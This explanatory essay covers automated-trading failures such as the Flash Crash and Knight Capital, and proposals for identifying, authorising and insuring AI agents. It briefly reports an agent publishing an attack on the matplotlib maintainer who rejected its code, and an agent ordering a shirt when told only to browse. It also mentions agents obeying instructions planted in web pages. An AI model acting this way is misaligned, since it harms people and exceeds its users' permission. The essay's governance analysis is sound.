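On 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. That October, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the report's summary.

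Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the order was filled, and it finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale on this scale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

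Under the 9% rule, heavy trading counted as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within seconds, bought many of the contracts at first, then started selling them to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the rule, that volume justified selling roughly 2,400 more contracts, 12 times what these firms had absorbed. A human broker might well have noticed that real buyers were disappearing.

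By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and offers to buy were below 1% of their morning level. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the pause starts automatically when a chain of stop orders (instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level) would move the price too far. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market reopened with an auction, and prices steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, which suggests that the return of buyers mattered more than an end to the selling.

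The five-second pause was too short for a person to find out what was happening, but long enough for other programs to respond with new orders. The exchange's owner, CME Group, pointed out in testimony that share prices kept falling after the pause because the stock market had no equivalent. CME was praising its own product, but the official report also credited the pause.

Many share-trading firms had set their own software to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check for errors. Pausing made sense for each firm, but when many paused at once, few buyers remained. Some staff switched to manual trading but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

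Orders to buy or sell at any price then reached "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers posted only because they had to quote a price at all times. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, but an investor who had sold at 55% below that price got no relief.

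### Arguments over the cause

The official report did not name the fund company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) says other reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company said it had not meant to disrupt the market. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*).

Researchers have disagreed about how much the large sale mattered. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders priced to trade immediately, which would mean it had waited for buyers rather than pushing the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept the best available price. Another study found signs of unusually one-sided trading hours before the crash.

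Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini trades account by account and found that high-frequency traders behaved on the day of the crash as they had on the previous three days. Together with slower firms that also bought and resold within the day, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Nobody in the E-mini market had a formal duty to keep buying. On this evidence, the crash could happen without these traders panicking or malfunctioning, because their ordinary behaviour had never provided the protection a large seller needed.

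In 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, the offence for which Michael Coscia went to prison, and said that his false orders had at times made up more than a fifth of all E-mini sell orders on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. But he had switched off the program placing those orders about five minutes before the price reached its lowest point, so he probably added to the selling pressure rather than causing the crash alone. Investigators had a record of every E-mini trade, with account numbers, but took nearly five years to charge him.

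### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function originally counted the shares bought so that it would stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. In 2012 they reused the old function's activation signal for a new feature. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

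From 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the reused signal reached the eighth server and activated the old function. It kept buying and selling after the orders were complete, when a human broker would have stopped.

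In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and could not stop trading. The account holding those positions had a $2 million limit, but no system enforced it. Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the problem while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began malfunctioning in the same way.

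Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the losses on the rest. People were present throughout, but they could do little without a clear warning, a working limit or a way to stop the software.

### Limits, pauses and off-switches

The SEC had already adopted the main US rule against this kind of accident, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and it applied to Knight from July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if the order exceeds a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker is responsible even when a customer directs the trading, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the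 rule, but they had not considered whether the router might malfunction. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

Regulators also replaced some of the firms' separate pauses with shared ones. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, a trial began that stopped trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. A single mistaken trade could trigger this pause, so from 2013 exchanges introduced price bands. They work like this for most large companies' shares:

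- The exchange averages the share's price over the past five minutes and generally forbids trades more than 5% above or below it.
- If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes on all exchanges.

Exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but the thresholds were so high that the Flash Crash did not trigger them. Since 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes (except late in the day), and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

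Since 2018 the European Union has required trading firms to test their algorithms, tell regulators they use them, and have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel every outstanding order. Firms' records must also identify the algorithm behind each order. The US has focused more on people. Since 2017 the people mainly responsible for designing a broker's share-trading algorithms have had to pass an exam and register. In 2015 the CFTC proposed registering automated traders and giving officials access to their source code, but it dropped the plan in 2020 after the industry objected strongly.

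### Have the repairs worked?

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that it had worked as intended and found no sign that traders had rushed to sell before a halt. The group was partly judging its own members' system, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts, but the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

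China's new circuit breaker fared much worse in January 2016. It paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators withdrew the system that night, after four days of use. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell early, and because the thresholds were so close together, the first pause was a sign that a closure was near. Individuals did most of the trading in China, so a halt can make people rush to sell even without automation.

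On 24 August 2015, the US price bands also spread disruption from shares to exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a set of shares, and its price normally stays close to their combined value because dealers profit from closing any gap. That morning, trading pauses in some of the shares made the funds difficult to value. Dealers withdrew, the funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings, and the bands then paused trading in the funds too. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 funds and shares that day. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a paused share.

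Checks on orders work well only if they block all of a mistaken order. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but he could dismiss it without scrolling through them. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million. The automatic block prevented far more damage than the warnings did, which is good evidence for using hard limits instead of warnings that a busy person can dismiss.

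### AI agents as traders

Regulators became much more concerned in 2026 about AI agents that could devise their own trading strategies. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

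In December 2025 FINRA, which supervises US brokers, discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report for the first time (Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). One risk it named was an agent acting beyond its user's intention. FINRA encouraged firms to develop supervision specific to agents (Deschamps Marquis, *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*).

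In Britain, a parliamentary committee accused regulators of waiting to see what happened. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank rejected this in April, saying it was already running simulations. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify a crisis, and that the Bank was working with other institutions to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) also raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. Popowicz (2026) reports in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for a kill switch in September.

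Breeden also cited evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so these warnings rest on simulations and on what agents have done elsewhere. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

If a kill switch disconnected only the AI agents, and they had been doing much of the buying, prices could collapse as they did in the stock market in May 2010. Briefly stopping trading for everyone, as the five-second pause in Chicago did, would avoid this. Breeden doubts that a person can realistically approve everything an agent does, so markets will probably have to rely mainly on automatic limits.

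### What other systems lack

These repairs may not work in most other places where AI agents act, because markets had advantages that those places lack. An order reaches a US stock exchange only through a member firm, which must obey the exchange's rules and can lose its licence. The Market Access Rule works because regulators could put the checks at that point of entry. Anyone can send a complaint to a public office or open a web page without a licensed firm vouching for them. Card networks are the most similar to markets, since they have members and a rulebook and can reverse payments.

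Exchanges can also use prices to identify mistaken trades. A trade 60% away from the price a few minutes earlier is almost certainly a mistake, and cancelling it returns the shares and the money. A complaints office has no comparable number for judging a letter, and publishing somebody's private messages cannot be reversed the way a trade can.

Markets keep unusually good records, but even these were incomplete. The E-mini traded on one exchange, so investigators could follow every account. Shares traded on many exchanges, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a combined record of orders, but brokers only began reporting to it in 2020. Ordinary websites have no common record, so an agent that visits 50 of them leaves its activity in 50 separate logs under different account names.

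A company that runs agents can add some safeguards without its competitors' cooperation. It can set a spending limit that software enforces, have a second person check each update, and decide in advance who may switch an agent off. Knight had none of these safeguards for its router. A market-wide pause is harder to copy because someone must have authority over every participant. The exchange in Chicago could pause trading in the E-mini because it traded nowhere else.

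## What could do the job the absent person used to do?

Nobody can pause every agent on the web the way the exchange in Chicago paused trading in the E-mini. Most proposals for AI agents are therefore meant to restore one of the things a person's presence used to provide: a way to count people, a way to learn who is behind an act, someone to pay for harm, or a pause before something serious happens.

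### Counting people without naming them

A ticket shop that sells six seats per customer needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same person, but it doesn't need that person's name. Proof of personhood is a credential designed for this. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta describes a version she and other researchers proposed in 2024. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, and each website sees the holder under a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records about that person.

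A simplified version works like this:

1. The issuer checks that Ana is a real person whom it has not enrolled before, for example by scanning her iris. It then signs a credential tied to a secret number, k, which stays on her phone.
2. When Ana joins a website called w, her phone computes a pseudonym, p = f(k, w). The function f always gives the same result for the same inputs, and nobody can work backwards from p to k.
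3. The phone sends p with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the issuer signed Ana's credential and that p comes from its secret number.

If Ana tries to open a second account on the same website, her phone produces the same p, so the website refuses. Another website has a different w, so it receives a different p, and the two sites cannot match the two values even if they compare lists.

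The proof shows that someone is using Ana's credential, but not that Ana is acting. She may have let an agent use it, or rented it out. DiResta expects a market in rented "mule" accounts, like the one that already exists in banking. Hired workers undermined CAPTCHAs in a similar way, but one worker could solve thousands of puzzles, whereas each person gets only one credential per issuer. Under that limit, Michael Smith, who used 1,040 streaming accounts to collect royalties, would have had to recruit 1,040 people. After the subscription fee, each account earned him about $85 a month, so he could have paid each person up to that much without losing money. Many people might have accepted, but any of them could have reported him.

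Coercion is harder to deal with than resale. If an employer or an abusive partner takes over someone's credential, the victim can't open another account, because the website will treat it as a duplicate. Issuers can cancel and replace a credential, but making that easy for victims also makes it easy for people who have sold theirs.

Every way of checking that a person is unique excludes somebody. DiResta points out that some people have no eyes or hands to scan, and that manual work can wear away fingerprints. Failed checks in India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, have reportedly kept people from food rations they were entitled to. Systems based on passports depend on the state, and systems in which existing members vouch for new ones are hard for newcomers and isolated people to join.

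A website also has to trust the issuer. In a leaked recording from 2025, the founder of one issuer, Humanity Protocol, admitted that the company had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs" as human. DiResta recommends having several issuers, so that no single company can decide who counts as a person. But one person could then get a credential from each issuer. If a streaming service accepted credentials from five issuers, Smith would have needed only 208 people.

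People may be least willing to use these credentials on social media, where counting people matters most. In a survey DiResta conducted with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, over three-quarters of Americans were willing to use credentials for their finances or health care, but only about a quarter were willing to use them on social media. They have some reason for caution, since identity systems tend to spread to new uses. The US government introduced Social Security numbers in 1936 to keep track of pension payments, and the card stated that it was not for identification, but by 1970 banks had to collect the numbers.

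### Knowing whose agent it is

Proof of personhood would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the charting software matplotlib. He needed to know who was behind an AI agent, and a personhood credential is designed to conceal its holder's identity. DiResta recounts that after Shambaugh rejected code from the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, it published a blog post attacking him as weak and insecure. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deployed an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice "finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible".

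Signed traffic is a partial answer. The user-agent string that Amazon and Perplexity argued about is only a label that software gives itself. To sign its traffic, an agent's provider creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its web domain. Its software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the website's address and the time. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the signed parts or used a different key. Signing the time also makes it hard to reuse an old request. The IETF, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard format for these signatures in 2024.

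A valid signature proves that someone with the private key recently signed those parts of the request. If the provider has kept the key safe, the website can identify the domain the agent comes from and treat it according to its past behaviour. But the signature is not evidence that a user wanted the action, because an agent following instructions planted in a web page still signs its requests correctly. A domain is also not a legal person, and almost anyone can register one for a few dollars.

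A provider may run a million agents, and an agent identifier can specify which one sent a request. A registry can link that identifier to a company or a person. Alan Chan and colleagues call this link identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). A registry would also need a rule for whether copies of an agent get new identifiers.

### Writing down the permission

A website that knows whose agent it is dealing with still needs to know what the agent is allowed to do. Many users give an agent their password. *Back to the Future*, a post by NIST, the US agency for technical standards, objects that this lets the agent impersonate the user and makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. NIST would rather each agent have its own credentials, tied to its user's identity.

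Suppose a customer wants an agent to find her a cheaper electricity tariff. Under OAuth, a standard that people already use to connect one app to another, she logs in to her supplier herself and approves a specific permission. For example, she might allow the agent, until 31 December, to read her bills and switch her to a tariff of at most £120 a month. The supplier gives the agent a token that represents this permission. Each time the agent asks for something, the supplier checks that the token is genuine, covers the request, and has neither expired nor been cancelled by the customer.

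Simple tokens work for anyone who has them, so a thief can use a stolen one. NIST recommends tying the token to a cryptographic key that the agent must prove it holds. The supplier can make cancellation effective by checking each token's status before accepting it or by issuing tokens that expire quickly. With a five-minute token, an agent can continue for at most five minutes after the customer cancels its permission, while a 30-day token that the supplier doesn't check could let it continue for a month.

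Agents may also pass work to other agents. The safe rule is that each agent can pass on only part of its authority. The customer's agent could hire a comparison service and let it read her bills but not switch her tariff. NIST mentions draft standards for carrying permissions along such a chain.

A written permission would have prevented the dispute about the shirt that an agent ordered after its user had told it only to look. The retailer would have received a token that allowed only browsing and refused the order. Written permissions work less well for instructions that leave room for judgement. For example, a tariff of £115 a month with a large exit fee satisfies the customer's written limit, though she may not want it. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) sees the new part of the problem as turning a person's instruction into limits that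 another organisation can check, without telling that organisation more about the person than it needs to know.

### Having somebody to answer for it

These records show who had technical permission, but someone else may have to pay. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry would link every agent to one or more identified people or companies. Each agent would also carry legal terms that software checks as the agent acts, and the responsible person or another authority could revoke the agent's authority.

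Registration is the part of AULA most likely to work without the rest. It would give a victim somebody to sue, and it would meet the need that Hadfield and Koh identified when they compared AI agents with people and companies, which already have registers. But it would not establish liability, so the baker whose ovens an agent flooded would still have to prove that someone was careless. If the registered owner were a company with no assets, she might win and collect nothing. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among AULA's limits, and they have not yet tested the architecture empirically.

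An agent might also outlive its owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner's death. They compare it to a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind several companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or stop its software. But unlike a ship, which is valuable and has to come into port, a copy of a program may be worth nothing and run in another country, so the comparison works best for agents that keep money where a court can seize it.

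A deposit can deter fraud even if nobody ever finds out who paid it, because the money is already there to be taken. Suppose a fraud brings in $10,000 and a website recognises half of all such frauds. A deposit of more than $20,000 would make the fraud unprofitable on average. Few people could afford to put down $20,000 to have an agent shop for them, but a provider could post one deposit for many users, and would then have a reason to check who they are. Someone other than the website should decide when a provider loses its deposit, because a website that keeps lost deposits has an incentive to find fault.

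Insurance spreads the cost further. The heating agent's expected damage was only $5 per building each freezing weekend, so an insurer could cover a building for slightly more than that and require a minimum temperature. But that price assumes the floods are independent. If a faulty update caused 5,000 floods of $50,000 each in one weekend, instead of the expected ten, the claims would come to $250 million. Insurers also have little experience with agents, which makes such risks hard to estimate.

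Registration and insurance could work together for AI agents as they do for cars. A number plate lets a victim trace the car, and compulsory insurance means that someone can usually pay. Britain's insurers also fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI agents would help victims when a registry didn't work, though careful providers would pay for harm caused by others.

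### Limiting the act

Everything so far depends on an agent declaring itself or on somebody identifying it later. Loosemore doubts that organisations can rely on this, because an agent in the user's own browser or phone may send the same cookies and device signals as the user. He advises organisations to treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the act, and to limit the act itself before anything important happens.

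The electricity supplier might do this in four ways, all of which apply to everyone:

- A cap limits the damage before anyone notices. The supplier might allow only one change of tariff a month, or hold back refunds above £200.
- A fresh confirmation asks the customer whether she really wants to close her account. It has to reach her by a route the agent doesn't control, so an email proves little if the agent manages her inbox.
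- A receipt shows her what happened in her name. People who made the change themselves already knew, but someone who has delegated the work needs to be told.
- A way to undo the change gives her time to act on the receipt, for instance by letting her return to her old tariff within 14 days.

These limits work on undeclared agents because the supplier doesn't have to decide who is clicking. A cap on refunds stops a hijacked agent, a thief with a stolen password and a customer who types an extra zero. In the same way, Citigroup's automatic block stopped more than half of a trader's mistaken order.

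The drawback is that the limits apply to everyone, including customers who do everything themselves. Confirmations are particularly easy to overuse. NIST compares an agent that keeps asking for approval to a known attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one. The supplier should therefore save confirmations for acts that are unusual or hard to reverse.

Loosemore also recommends checking the signature and permissions of any agent that declares itself, and refusing unsigned agents on that channel. But if the supplier applies strict rules to declared agents while others can get in through the customer's browser, providers have a reason not to declare theirs. The supplier could offer declared agents something in return, such as higher caps or fewer confirmations. NIST similarly concludes that consumers will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also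 the easy one.

Limits on each act do little to reduce the number of acts. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each taxpayer was entitled to object, so a cap of one objection per person would not have helped. The municipality needed a faster way to deal with objections, or better valuations.

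Loosemore thinks payments show that signed instructions, restricted payment methods and good records can work together, but he doesn't know whether the approach will suit benefits, health or housing. Mistakes are often harder to undo in those services. A shop can refund a customer in full a week later, but restoring someone's housing benefit a week late may not stop an eviction.

### What governments and standards bodies have done

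The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released on 29 June, would turn several of these ideas into US law. It would give users of large online platforms a right to appoint an agent, and would require the platforms to provide an interface through which agents could act on the same terms as the user. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

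In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agent would have to follow its user's directions and reasonable expectations, keep records in real time, and get her specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. The user could cancel the agent's authority at any time, and the FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking these duties. Under the draft, NIST would also have to find or write standards for limited, revocable permissions and for checking an agent's identity.

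*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, July 2026) describes a registry of "trusted" agents. Under the June draft, however, the FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it would have up to 180 days to evaluate them. The draft doesn't clearly prevent an agent from using the interfaces in the meantime, so a new entry in the register might show only that a provider had vouched for itself.

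Warner introduced this version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 21 July as S. 5051. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it does not settle when an agent can bind its user or who bears the loss when a properly authenticated agent exceeds its instructions. The bill also does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet's does. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January.

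NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards could identify agents, limit their permissions and link their actions to a human's approval. The project would begin with agents that organisations run on their own systems and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That makes sense as a first step, because a company can control its own agents, but it postpones the problem of external agents, which shops and public offices face.

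The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In October, NIST continued its series of posts on the subject with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On the project's official page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis. NIST is planning a demonstration and a practical guide, but neither would require anyone to identify an agent.

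Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies also have no unified system for establishing the identity of their own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### The case against compulsory identification

A law could go further and require every agent to carry an identifier linked to a person or company. That would have helped Shambaugh, but it would also affect people who use agents to read. Someone can look up an illness or an opposition party without logging in or registering. If she sends an agent instead, the identifier could create a record of what she wanted to know. DiResta gives the example of an activist under an authoritarian government, who may need to show that she is human without revealing who she is.

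Warner's draft shows how far such a duty could reach, even though it covers only agents that use the large platforms' special interfaces. A person who runs an agent solely for herself counts as a provider, so she too would have to register with the FTC. Large companies can hire someone to handle registration, but a hobbyist may give up.

One compromise is to give each agent a number that works like a number plate. Websites would see only the number, and the registry would reveal the name behind it if a court ordered it to. This would protect people from curious websites, but not from leaks or a government that controls the courts. Websites could also combine their records if each agent used the same number everywhere. The pseudonyms in a personhood credential are designed to prevent this.

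Compulsory identification is also hardest to enforce against the people it is aimed at. A fraudster has no reason to register an agent that can pass for a human in an ordinary browser. To enforce the rule, websites would need to make visitors without an identifier prove they were human, so the rule could end up burdening everyone. DiResta, who supports personhood credentials, warns that such infrastructure could fill the internet with checkpoints. She wants much of the internet to remain open to people who have proved nothing about themselves.

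Identification would also give large platforms more power over which agents may act. Amazon complained that Comet did not identify itself, but an agent that does identify itself is easy to block. A shop could admit its own agent and refuse a rival that finds customers better prices elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* argues that truly independent agents could counterbalance the platforms, for example by helping people avoid dark patterns. Platforms that profit from those patterns would have good reason to block these agents.

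Warner's draft would combine identification with a duty to admit agents on fair terms. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could then appeal. This is better than identification without a right of access, but a start-up might run out of money while the FTC decided what was fair. The duty would not apply to smaller shops, or directly to companies such as Cloudflare, which screen traffic for many websites and keep lists of the bots they recognise. An agent missing from such a list could be blocked on thousands of sites at once.

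It therefore makes more sense to require identification for particular acts than to require it of every agent. An electricity supplier has good reason to ask who sent an agent that is trying to close a customer's account, but hardly any reason to ask who sent one that is only reading the price list.
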